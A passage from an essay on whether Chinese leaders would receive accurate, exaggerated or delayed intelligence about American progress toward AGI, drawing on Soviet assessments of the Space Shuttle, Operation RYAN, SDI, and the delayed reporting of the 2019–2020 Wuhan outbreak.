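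Even so, an honest reader of the FSB's polling could have been optimistic about an invasion. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence think tank, saw surveys that the FSB had commissioned in February 2022. Their paper *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, written as the invasion began, reported that 40% of respondents would not defend Ukraine and that only 27% trusted the presidency. About half of those who would not fight said they would "adapt and survive". The analysts, who had no reason to flatter Putin, thought that an occupation would be a major gamble but that Russia had a good chance of destroying the institutions Ukrainians trusted and replacing many of the others.

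American and British intelligence were also too pessimistic about Ukraine. They expected Kyiv to fall within weeks, partly because they relied too heavily on Russia's own estimates of its forces. An American official regretted that they had no Russian general on the payroll to tell them, "I haven't written an honest report in my entire career."

It is still unclear whether the FSB passed on its polling accurately. King's College London's *What does the war in Ukraine tell us about Russian intelligence* says an intelligence failure could have happened in collecting, analysing or delivering the information, and that the policymakers themselves may have been at fault. Only some of these would count as distorted reporting. Morale is also a poor stand-in for technology. A nation's will to fight can change within days of an invasion, as Ukraine's may have, while a Chinese engineer can test now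 how well an American model writes code. But a forecast of when someone will build AGI is more like a forecast of morale, because nobody can test it in advance.

These cases are all famous because a ruler was badly surprised. Historians write less about intelligence chiefs who accurately reported a rival's strength to rulers who then acted sensibly, so we can't tell from these cases how often officials play a rival down. Meltyukhov argues that the Soviet records have the opposite bias, because editors have tended to publish the reports that later events confirmed, making Soviet intelligence look better than it was.

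### What Chinese commentators write about American AI

Some Chinese scholars play down American AI in public. In September 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The scholar Jiang Yuhao responded in the Chinese policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that a new name would not make the technology more useful. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argued that enormous spending by American companies had not produced broad gains in productivity. Citing a United Nations trade body, he wrote that the gains had gone mainly to software developers and data centre operators.

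Jiang also argued that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive work, such as editing documents and summarising meetings, and can't master the unwritten knowledge people use to run a factory. Economists call this problem Polanyi's paradox. He blamed a few large companies for steering research toward replacing workers, and recommended open-source models and public computing facilities instead, citing China's "AI Plus" programme as an example.

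A careful economist in any country could make the productivity argument. It is also poor evidence of how close anyone is to AGI, since a laboratory could be nearly there before most businesses had changed how they work. Jiang's description of what the models can do is much weaker. By the autumn of 2026 the best American models were doing advanced mathematics and long programming projects. An official who repeated the part about summarising meetings would understate American progress, even if he believed what he was saying.

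The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, is closer to propaganda. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, it asked Chinese experts for their views. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. An adviser who shared this view would describe the warnings to his superiors as a commercial trick, and might leave out that the developers seemed worried by how fast their models were improving.

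But the same article, which Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprinted, acknowledged the American lead. It cited a Stanford index that put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at just 2.7%, and then quoted a JPMorgan analysis that still placed the United States ahead in capability. Officials can presumably acknowledge the American lead in a memo if a Party newspaper can do so in print.

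Published commentary is therefore an uncertain guide to what officials report privately. Internal reporting exists partly to tell officials what newspapers can't print, so Xi may read much franker accounts of American AI than the public does. But AP found that censorship had reached internal reports too, and officials can judge what is safe to write from what policy journals have already published. Jiang may well believe everything in his article, but a ministry could still choose to send it upward ahead of a more worrying one because the minister would enjoy reading it.

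## The view that American progress would be overstated

An article like Jiang's would be much less welcome in an intelligence service. If the Ministry of State Security told Xi that American AI was mostly sales talk, and an American company then built AGI, everyone would remember the ministry's mistake. If the ministry instead predicted every year that AGI was two years away, it could explain each missed date by saying that the Americans had run into delays, or that its warnings had spurred China to keep up.

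Suppose an official expects to suffer ten times as much for missing a breakthrough as for raising a false alarm. If he puts the probability of a breakthrough at *p*, warning is safer for him whenever 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. He will therefore send the same warning whether he thinks a breakthrough is 10% likely or 90% likely, and his superior can't tell which from reading it.

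Organisations seeking larger budgets also have a reason to exaggerate American progress. A Chinese laboratory can make a stronger case for more chips, and a security agency for more staff, if the Americans seem formidable. Budgets have this effect in democracies as well, as the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s showed. The leader's own suspicions may matter most. If he already believes that the United States intends to contain China, an analyst who suspects a secret American programme will seem more perceptive to him than one who sees only companies competing for customers.

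The main evidence for this view comes from the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s, when officials were trying to understand American technology they couldn't easily match.

### A shuttle that could bomb Moscow

NASA, the American civilian space agency, justified the Space Shuttle partly by promising cheaper launches. Soviet researchers checked the figures and correctly found that the shuttle would save nothing. Some of them concluded that the Americans must be lying to hide another purpose, but according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, the Americans had deceived themselves about the savings.

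In early 1975 Dmitry Okhotsimsky, a department head at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, suggested to his colleague Yuri Sikharulidze that they work out what the shuttle was really for. Okhotsimsky had led the ballistic modelling for Sputnik and the first Soviet intercontinental missile. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* sets out the reasoning of the study the two men completed in 1976.

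They looked for anything the shuttle could do better than a disposable rocket. It was worse at lifting cargo, because the winged orbiter made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit. A disposable rocket of similar size could carry about three times the payload. The shuttle was also worse at manoeuvring in space, where by their figures it could change its speed by only 190 metres per second, against more than 2,000 for a rocket stage of the same weight. Its one advantage was that it could glide about 2,040 kilometres to either side of its path during descent, compared with 200 to 500 for a capsule.

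That range would let a shuttle take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the Earth once and land back at the base. The US Air Force, not NASA, had asked for this ability. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze therefore concluded that the shuttle's main purpose was single-orbit military flights, and that its scientific missions from Florida were a good cover.

They thought these flights would be for reconnaissance in peacetime and bombing in war. The shuttle would approach from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north. It would dive into the atmosphere, release a nuclear weapon at a height of 67 kilometres, fire its engines to climb out again and glide home to California. The bomb would hit Moscow three to four minutes after release.

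The study didn't explain how the shuttle would release the bomb. The cargo bay doors were on top of the orbiter and could not open during re-entry. The study also gave the orbiter's mass as 68 tons, when it was about 100. It relied on a faulty translation that called the Defense Department the main future user of the shuttle, while the original American report had called it an important one. And it said a NASA flight plan would take the shuttle over Moscow, although NASA had designed the plan to avoid Soviet territory.

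They could have checked much of this. NASA's civilian plans were public. A later CIA report, described in The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery*, found that NASA documents and contractor studies were the Soviet Union's most important unclassified source on aerospace from the mid-1970s. Access to a rival's publications will not prevent an alarming misreading if the reader has decided that the publications are a cover.

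Sikharulidze's training may also have affected what he saw. He had helped plan how Soviet lunar capsules would skip off the atmosphere on their way home, and the imagined bombing run looked much like one of those flights. A Chinese expert in cyber operations might similarly see an American coding model mainly as a weapon.

Nobody involved seems to have lied, and Sikharulidze still defended his conclusions in a memoir published in 2017. But he was also rewarded for reaching them. Mstislav Keldysh, who directed the institute and was also president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set aside half an hour to hear the findings and stayed for two and a half hours. He added about a dozen senior names to the list of recipients. The institute got a larger part in the Soviet shuttle programme than in earlier space projects, and the two authors took two of the Academy's three seats on the council that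 oversaw it. Keldysh also asked Sikharulidze to follow all the Western literature on the shuttle, which meant he was now collecting the evidence on whether his own alarm was justified. Sikharulidze remembered finding an article that November about an American company's proposal to drop experimental warheads from a shuttle onto a test range in Alaska.

At least one expert, Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, told the authors that their report was "nonsense". His design bureau was to build the airframe of the Soviet shuttle. He had earlier designed a small spaceplane and may have understood the American shuttle better than anyone else in the country.

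### Why the Soviet Union built its own shuttle

This study could not have prompted the decision to build Buran, the Soviet shuttle, although veterans of the Soviet space programme later said it had frightened the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, into building it. The leadership approved Buran in a decree of 17 February 1976. The institute first printed the study on 26 February, and Keldysh signed it on 24 March. In *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*, Day credits the historian Bart Hendrickx with pointing out in a 2007 book that the decision came first. Emil Popov, who attended many of the high-level meetings before the decree, also denied that the study played any part. At most, it could have reassured leaders that they had made the right choice.

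The leaders' reasons were nonetheless largely military. The decree's first aim was to counter the likely adversary's efforts to expand the military use of space. The new craft had to carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American shuttle's capacity, although nobody had yet settled the design.

Other institutes had been studying the American shuttle since 1972, and at least one also believed the promised savings were a cover story. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet space research institute, recalled in 1995 that the planned increase in cargo had puzzled his staff. The Americans had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and bringing nothing back, but now they planned 60 flights a year, which would take up 1,770 tons and return 820. His researchers guessed that the real cargo would be experimental laser and particle-beam weapons, which engineers would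 need to bring home for adjustment.

Mozzhorin's staff rejected NASA's prices but accepted its flight schedule. The shuttle flew a little over 130 missions in total, about two years' worth at the advertised rate. Part of the exaggeration in Soviet assessments therefore came from American publicity. An official in Beijing who repeats an American laboratory's most confident forecast could mislead Xi in the same way, even without exaggerating it.

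It isn't clear how much these suspicions influenced the decree, because nobody has established when Mozzhorin's institute did its work. The Space Review warns that nearly everything known about the decision comes from memoirs and partisan histories. However, there is firmer evidence that the leaders had sober advice about the cost. In June 1974, Mozzhorin's institute and five others finished a joint study which concluded that a Soviet shuttle made little economic sense. The leaders went ahead anyway, apparently because they thought it vital to keep level with the United States. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

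Much like the Soviet analysis of the shuttle, Jiang's complaint about American AI starts with huge spending that the expected economic gains don't seem to justify. He concludes that the Americans are wasting their money, but a more suspicious reader of the same figures could conclude that they are hiding what the money is for.

### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made the search for signs of such an attack the agency's top priority. The operation's name, RYAN, came from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

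A detailed American account of the operation is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which remained secret until 2015. The board, an independent panel, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. According to its report, Andropov created a special institute to run the operation and ignored its pleas for more time. The institute's first instructions to KGB stations abroad were due by November 1981. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced poorly conceived requests.

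Some of the requests were odd. Moscow asked about movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. A later list, which the historian Simon Miles found in East German files (*The War Scare That Wasn't*, 2020), included unusually full government car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, museum closures and the mass slaughter of livestock.

A search for so many signs of approaching war will nearly always find some. The final list, which the intelligence services did not settle until 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had just a 1% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given month, independently of the others, an average month would produce about three signs, and only one month in twenty would produce none.

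Officers abroad could have filtered out the false signs, but they weren't free to do so, according to Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the KGB's London station while secretly spying for Britain. He said that stations had to report alarming information even when they were sceptical of it. An officer who noticed a blood drive would have to report it to Moscow, presumably without any doubts about what it meant, because the rules required only the evidence and not the officer's judgment. This omission could distort the reporting even when officers were honest.

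Andropov also criticized lukewarm responses. On a visit to Prague in 1981, he expressed strong disappointment with the Czechoslovak intelligence service's work. The interior minister, Jaromír Obzina, then told the Czechoslovak leadership in an emotional presentation that the United States would sooner or later launch a surprise nuclear attack. The service's foreign stations soon received a top-priority order to collect evidence. In East Germany, the foreign intelligence chief Markus Wolf considered RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", but his service cooperated too.

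Civilian experts also seem to have adjusted their views. In the early 1980s, many Soviet foreign affairs specialists considered American policy hostile but didn't expect it to lead to nuclear war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that they sounded gloomier by early 1983, probably because they realised that their views differed from the official one. The American missiles due to arrive in Europe that year could also explain the change. But if the board is right, a leader who consulted these specialists to check the KGB's reports would have heard his own fears repeated by both.

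RYAN also had a computer model. According to the board, it drew on 40,000 weighted pieces of data about military, economic and political strength, and rated Soviet power against an American score of 100. The KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45, and the KGB was sending results to the Politburo every month.

This was bad news about the Soviet Union's own performance, which fearful officials might have been expected to hide. The KGB may have found it easier to report because it didn't run the economy and because a worsening balance made its work more important. The model also had a serious idea behind it. Soviet growth was slowing, and a group of technical advisers had reportedly persuaded Andropov that his country would keep falling behind in science and economic power. It was doubtful, though, that American superiority would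 lead to an American attack.

### How frightened was the Kremlin?

Gordievsky's most dramatic claim concerns Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow, on 8 or 9 November, reporting an alert at American bases. He said the KGB feared that the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

The board partly supported him. It concluded that key Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might tempt it to strike first, and criticised American analysts who in 1984 had dismissed such talk as propaganda. It pointed to expensive or disruptive Soviet steps. From 1981, for example, missile submarines under repair had to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of the previous eight days. The board was more careful about the exercise itself, and said that the depth of Soviet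 concern was hard to gauge. When the report came out, the National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group that had fought for its release, announced that the war scare had been real. In an earlier posting, the group had suggested that the Soviets were both posturing and afraid.

Miles thinks the scare is largely a myth. He argues from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. That makes it unlikely that the Politburo was already receiving monthly results from a working model.

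Warsaw Pact intelligence also knew that Able Archer was an exercise. NATO held a similar one every year, and an East German report written beforehand described the scenario in detail and added that it did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. The Soviet side raised the alert level of some forces, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. The Politburo discussed only domestic business at its first meeting afterwards. No one has found Gordievsky's telegram, and KGB officers then in Washington do not remember it.

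Miles has much better evidence about the exercise than those who say it nearly led to war. His documents date from the time and come from the governments that were supposedly panicking, while most accounts of a near-war go back to Gordievsky. But some of his other witnesses are retired Soviet officials, who would have had reason to deny panicking, and most of the KGB's own files are still closed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's argument and uses it to warn about relying on American archives to learn what foreign leaders thought. He also asks how much danger had built up by 1983, since a different incident might have ended worse. Miles agrees that Soviet leaders were very worried about American military superiority.

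The top leaders may never have shared the fear their agencies reported. In July 1981, less than two months after his speech to the KGB, Andropov told the East German security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his word.

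RYAN is therefore good evidence that an authoritarian state can fill its reporting channels with exaggerated warnings, but weaker evidence that such warnings convince its leader. Andropov also created the demand for these warnings by announcing the threat before his officers went looking for it. For AGI, it would matter a good deal whether Xi has asked his agencies how close the Americans are to building it, or has told them that the Americans are close and asked for signs.

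### Star Wars and the weapons designers

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with lasers and particle beams in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. SDI is the closest of these cases to AGI because Soviet leaders had to judge an American technology that didn't yet exist, might never work and could upset the balance of power if it did.

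Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Party's Central Committee. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the body in charge of weapons development asked a commission chaired by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The commission concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, adds that Soviet scientists quickly suggested cheap ways around an American shield. The Soviet Union could spin its missiles so that a laser would not heat one spot for long, fit engines that burned out sooner, or release decoys.

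According to Podvig, the Soviet defence industry was quite enthusiastic about SDI because it was a chance to promote its own projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved two enormous packages of research and development. The Ministry of Radio Industry got one, for ground-based missile defences. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which ran the space industry, got the other, for space weapons. This second package included virtually every launcher and satellite programme the ministry already had, as well as Buran and the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the ministry probably included them to secure more reliable funding.

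Soviet designers could simply argue, as they had successfully before, that their country must have whatever the United States was developing, so they didn't need to exaggerate what the Americans could do. In November 1984, they won approval for an anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the Americans had tested a similar one. A Chinese laboratory could likewise ask for a giant data centre because an American company is building one, without saying whether AGI is near.

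The sceptics had the better technical case, but for two years they lost the argument over funding. Their own reports recommended further research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry. Leaders who worried about an arms race in space also had no alternative to the designers' proposals.

This changed after Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, at Reykjavik in October 1986. Two days after the meeting, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and by July 1987 it had a detailed programme of improved missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Most of these projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The ambitious space weapons lost support. In May 1987 the industry launched a prototype for an orbiting laser station, after officials had cancelled most of its experiments for fear of embarrassing Soviet diplomats. The prototype failed to reach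 orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

Gorbachev had doubts by March 1986, when he asked his advisers whether they should really be so afraid of SDI. The physicist Roald Sagdeev later said that if Americans had oversold the programme, "we Russians overbought it". Westwick thinks the anxiety lasted longer than most accounts suggest, with the defence ministry, the KGB and the military-industrial commission keeping up their opposition until 1989, while Podvig holds that Moscow had effectively dropped the issue by late 1987. Westwick and Podvig agree that the scientists and the weapons builders wanted different things, and that the leadership heard from both groups.

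Some of the fear was also more reasonable than it looks. Soviet officers worried that a laser that could destroy a missile could also strike targets on the ground. In 1985 two American defence analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that a laser system powerful enough for missile defence could burn down cities within minutes. Physicists who advised the State Department replied that such attacks were feasible but that nuclear weapons would work better. The Soviet military was roughly right about the physics but overestimated how much the Americans would want to use lasers this way.

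The Soviet response to SDI partly supports the view that leaders would overestimate a rival. Agencies that stood to gain from an American threat used it to win programmes, even though the government's own experts had advised that the weapons were far off. But the overreaction was limited. The 1985 decision did not commit anyone to deploying anything, and Podvig doubts that the packages measurably strained the economy, since most of the projects already existed. The experts' estimate also reached the people in charge early and eventually prevailed.

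The Soviet sceptics' view prevailed partly because they could offer a cheap answer to the American programme. Jiang offers a similar answer for AI with open-source models and public computing facilities. But Soviet engineers could calculate how much a spinning missile or a faster-burning engine would reduce the damage from a laser. No one in Beijing can do a similar calculation for AGI, so an adviser who tells Xi that a cheap response will be enough has much less evidence to show him.

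## The view that the news would arrive late

An official with awkward news about American AI can also hold it back for a while. Delay is probably the safest way for him to distort a report. If he plays the news down or exaggerates it, the mistake stays on file under his name, but if he spends two months confirming an accurate report, he can say he was being careful, and that may be true. Even an honest official can distort a report this way without noticing.

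How long an analyst waits to report depends partly on how much certainty his superiors want. Suppose he starts out seeing a 10% chance that the United States is close to AGI. Each month he looks for a sign that is four times as likely to appear if the Americans are close as it is if they are not. If it appears every month, his estimate rises to 31%, then 64%, 88% and 97%. An analyst who is free to report a 30% chance will write in the first month. One whose department head wants 95% certainty will not write until the fourth, even if everything he reports is true.

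Each reviewer then adds to the delay. The Chinese report that passed through ninety-nine officials would have taken seven weeks if each had kept it for half a day.

A leader can't correct for a delay in his reports the way he can correct for a bias. If he knows that they arrive four months late, he can assume that the Americans have made progress since then, but he can't tell how much. If he has heard nothing, he can't tell whether nothing has happened or the report hasn't reached him yet.

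Until the report arrives, the leader is as badly wrong as one whose officials have played the news down. Even a delay of a few months can matter. If the Americans are two years from AGI and China would need eighteen months to build the computing power for its own programme, a six-month delay would leave China no time to spare.

Surprising news is especially likely to arrive late, because officials tend to report what their forms have headings for. One office may track American chips and another may track American research papers. If an American laboratory's models began to do most of its research, both offices might lack a heading for it.

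The best-documented Chinese case of news arriving late is the start of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, which the political scientist Dali Yang reconstructed in his book *Wuhan* (2024). The delay is striking because China had spent years building a system to prevent such delays.

### The alarm system built after SARS

When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in southern China in 2002, the government waited more than two months to report it. The disease infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774, according to *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology by the US Congressional Research Service.

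At the time, reports of disease went up the hierarchy once a month, level by level. In January 2004 China replaced this with an online system, which *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes. When a hospital enters a case, the system alerts the district's disease control centre, and health officials in Beijing can see the entry at once. National standards required hospitals to report an unknown infectious disease within two hours.

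The system worked for some outbreaks. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, mentions bird flu in 2013 and plague in Inner Mongolia in November 2019, when the authorities alerted the public after only two cases. In July 2019, more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about a traveller arriving with a fever. Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), said that year that there would never be another SARS incident.

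But the system depended on hospitals choosing to use it. Doctors could enter cases only through a designated office in their hospital. The two-hour rule was not legally binding, and China CDC had no power to enforce it. Lv and colleagues also point out that a local health official takes binding orders from the city's leaders, who control his career, and only non-binding guidance from the health ministry above him. After 2007 the law put local governments in charge of all but the most serious health emergencies, so the officials with the most to lose from a report could decide how to make it.

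### From the hospitals to the city

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist in Wuhan, told her superiors about three members of one family with an unexplained pneumonia. She reasoned that all three were unlikely to have caught it at once unless it was infectious. The same day, a genomics company phoned another hospital, Wuhan Central, to say that a patient's sample contained a new coronavirus.

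Hospitals reported such cases by telephone to their local disease control centres, which had counted 25 by 30 December. Some doctors later said they had been unsure how to enter the cases because they didn't fit the standard list of infections. Yet the system had a category for "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause), and health authorities reminded hospitals of it every year.

At 3:10 p.m. on 30 December, the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals an urgent notice giving them fifty minutes to email details of every such case from the past week. The city therefore knew about the outbreak within about three days of Zhang's report. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central, had seen a patient with an unexplained fever on 16 December, but doctors in any country might take two weeks to see a pattern in a few odd cases during flu season.

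### From Wuhan to Beijing

Someone leaked the notice online within twelve minutes. That evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central, warned his former classmates in a private chat group and attached a laboratory report that Ai had circulated. Gao learned of the outbreak from social media the same day. His multimillion-case reporting system had not alerted him. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, Yang (2026) compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940.

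Wuhan's health commission notified Beijing on 31 December, and the first team of national experts left for the city at once. News of the outbreak had reached the capital in about four days, though only after a leak. Beijing took much longer to accept that the disease was spreading between people, which Zhang had suspected on 27 December.

Some doctors kept quiet out of fear. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and national news outlets repeated the warning. A hospital official severely rebuked Ai the next morning, and on 3 January the police made Li sign a letter of reprimand. The same day a district official told Wuhan Central that it should report the disease "only after superiors had notified us". Hospitals soon needed approval from both the city and the province to enter a confirmed case in the online system.

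The city also narrowed the definition of a case. From 3 January, patients generally counted only if they had a link to the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first patients worked. Yang told Peaple in *Dali Yang* (2024) that this excluded the family Zhang had reported, who had not been to the market. A count limited to people linked to the market could not show that the disease had spread beyond it.

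Some of the experts had honest reasons for a narrow definition. They worried that a wider one would include too many flu patients to test. They also remembered that SARS had come from animals, and most of the cases they saw fitted that pattern. The visiting teams relied on local colleagues for information, and one epidemiologist who arrived on 9 January recalled hearing that the illness was not much worse than seasonal flu.

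Wuhan's health commission published no updates on the outbreak while the city held its annual political meetings from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January it lowered the case total from 59 to 41, and the total stayed there until 16 January, while Hubei province held its own meetings in the city. Local leaders depend on economic growth and public calm for promotion, and Lv and colleagues argue that these incentives explain the silence. Yang thinks nobody needed to give an explicit order. The timing is suspicious, but the narrow case definition and the approval rules would have kept the count low in any month.

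Others besides Wuhan's leaders held news back. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), AP reported from internal bulletins that China CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January. AP could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. On 12 January the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles from Wuhan. He said he told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, but the bulletins did not include his cases.

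China's national health ministry, the National Health Commission, also forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission, according to *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), another AP investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times. The commission later said it wanted to prevent accidental leaks of the virus and get consistent results. Three government laboratories had decoded the genome by 5 January, but they released it only after Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, published his own version on 11 January. Zhang had already warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious.

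A case in Thailand on 13 January finally alarmed officials in Beijing. On 14 January, 18 days after Zhang Jixian's report, the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. According to a memo of the meeting, human-to-human transmission was possible and everyone had to prepare for a pandemic.

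### From Beijing to the public

China CDC began its highest level of emergency response on 15 January, without announcing it. The National Health Commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions marked not for public disclosure. China CDC had just put Li Qun, who ran its emergency centre, in charge of a group drawing up emergency plans, but he said on state television that day that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

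Once officials started looking, Wuhan's daily count of new cases rose from four to 17 to 136. On 18 January a Wuhan housing district of 40,000 households held its annual New Year banquet, although Ma had reportedly advised limiting large gatherings.

A new team of experts that included Yuen and Zhong Nanshan, who had helped identify SARS, finished its assessment in Wuhan on 19 January and took its findings to senior officials in Beijing. On 20 January Zhong announced on national television that the virus passed between people, and Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak. On 23 January the authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

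Officials stayed publicly silent for six days after the teleconference partly because they were waiting for proof. The memo had called human-to-human transmission possible, but the experts did not confirm it until 19 January. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, told AP that this was "not an unreasonable delay". The epidemiologist Benjamin Cowling added that officials who raise an alarm too early lose credibility. But the officials were privately preparing for a pandemic and could have told the public what they suspected. AP's estimates suggest that more than 3,000 people had caught the virus by 20 January.

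Even short delays allowed many more infections because the outbreak was growing so fast. According to China CDC's later data, it became 100 to 200 times larger between 2 and 30 January, so it was doubling about every four days. At that rate, a week's delay more than triples the number of cases. Similarly, a study cited in the New York Times investigation estimated that acting a week earlier could have prevented two-thirds of infections.

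### What Xi knew on 7 January

In a speech to the Politburo Standing Committee on 3 February, Xi said that he had set requirements for controlling the disease when he chaired its meeting on 7 January (official English text in Qiushi Journal, *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response*, 2020). If he did so, the news took only about eight days to get from Gao to Xi, and Xi shared responsibility for the thirteen days of public silence that followed.

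He had a reason to claim an early start. The Japan Times (2020) described the release of the speech in mid-February as an apparent attempt to calm public anger. State media reports at the time of the 7 January meeting did not mention the virus, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, first mentioned it on 21 January. He also did not say in the speech what the requirements were.

Yet the claim is awkward for Xi, because people could ask why he didn't warn them. It is also plausible, since Ma held the teleconference to pass on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and a vice premier, so Xi had certainly heard of the outbreak by 14 January. He may well have given some order a week earlier about what his officials described as a small cluster of pneumonia linked to a market.

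Yang told Peaple that Xi went ahead with a visit to Myanmar because national experts, who had seen only the restricted case counts, thought the outbreak was under control. That can't be the whole explanation, since the trip began on 17 January, three days after Ma's warning. By then, Xi either hadn't understood how serious the warning was or had decided to act as if things were normal.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said in late January that he could disclose information only with authorisation, and Xi later complained that officials at every level waited for him to decide. Both complaints are probably fair. Swaine (2020) blames both local and central authorities for the failure in early reporting, but thinks Beijing otherwise largely followed its crisis procedures.

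### An outbreak at home and a breakthrough abroad

The outbreak in Wuhan was local bad news, and the city's leaders controlled the hospitals that could report it. No Chinese official has such control over news of an American AI model. If a company in San Francisco releases one, thousands of Chinese engineers can read about it the same day, and a mayor who silenced those in his own city would not stop the news from spreading. The delay in news passing from the hospitals to the city therefore has no close counterpart for AI that is already public.

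Much of the delay between Wuhan and Beijing would also disappear. Warnings from places that Wuhan's officials didn't control, including the Thai case and the work of Hong Kong scientists, did a lot to end that delay. *Wuhan*, Cheng's (2026) review of Yang's book, stresses the importance of such outside sources. Nearly all news of American AI starts outside the control of Chinese officials, so each new model an American company announced would alert Beijing as the Thai case did.

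Chinese leaders could only guess at research that American companies keep secret, or learn of it from a leak or a spy, and their officials would want confirmation. In January 2020, confirming a coronavirus case in Wuhan required a positive test and then a wait while a laboratory in Beijing sequenced the sample. An intelligence officer with a single source inside an American laboratory might have to wait much longer for a second source.

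A narrow definition could also cause as much trouble for AI as it did for the virus. If a ministry measured the American lead only by models on sale, its figures would leave out progress on unreleased ones. The experts in Wuhan had a good deal of accurate information but interpreted it as if the new epidemic would be like the previous one. Chinese AI experts could similarly judge the next American advance by the last one, even if they had no fear of their superiors.

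Officials might also delay a report until a politically better time. News that the United States was widening its lead would be unwelcome just before a Party congress, and the next one is due in 2027. A ministry that had promised to catch up would be the most tempted to wait.

The delay between Beijing learning something and the public hearing it doesn't affect what Chinese leaders know, but it makes their knowledge hard for outsiders to judge. Anyone relying on the *People's Daily* in mid-January 2020 would have thought Beijing had barely noticed the virus, although China CDC was already on its highest alert. For the same reason, the interval between ChatGPT's release and the Politburo's first public mention of AGI is only an upper limit on how long its members took to hear about AGI.

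China has become faster at reporting outbreaks. It waited more than two months with SARS and about three weeks in 2020 before confirming that the new virus spread between people. In 2025 it passed laws that forbid officials to delay or interfere with reports and allow them to take the strictest measures before they know what is causing an outbreak. Since February 2026 it has also offered rewards to whoever first reports signs of a major outbreak. Yang expects these reforms to help, but doubts that they will make it safe to deliver bad news in the uncertain first days of an outbreak. The reforms also apply only to disease.

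American AI has so far improved much more slowly than the virus spread. At the rate the virus was spreading in January 2020, a three-week delay would make an outbreak nearly forty times larger, but a Chinese leader who heard about a new American model three weeks late would probably have lost little. Delay would be the main danger only if officials held reports back for many months, or if American progress became so fast that a few weeks mattered. Progress could become that fast if AI systems took over most of the work of improving their successors. Much of that work would happen inside the American companies, where Chinese officials would find it hardest to confirm.

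## The view that leaders would be told roughly the truth

Chinese officials can confirm most of what they hear about American AI from public sources. American laboratories publish papers, sell access to their models and announce test scores, and outside groups rerun many of the tests. Unreleased models are the main exception.

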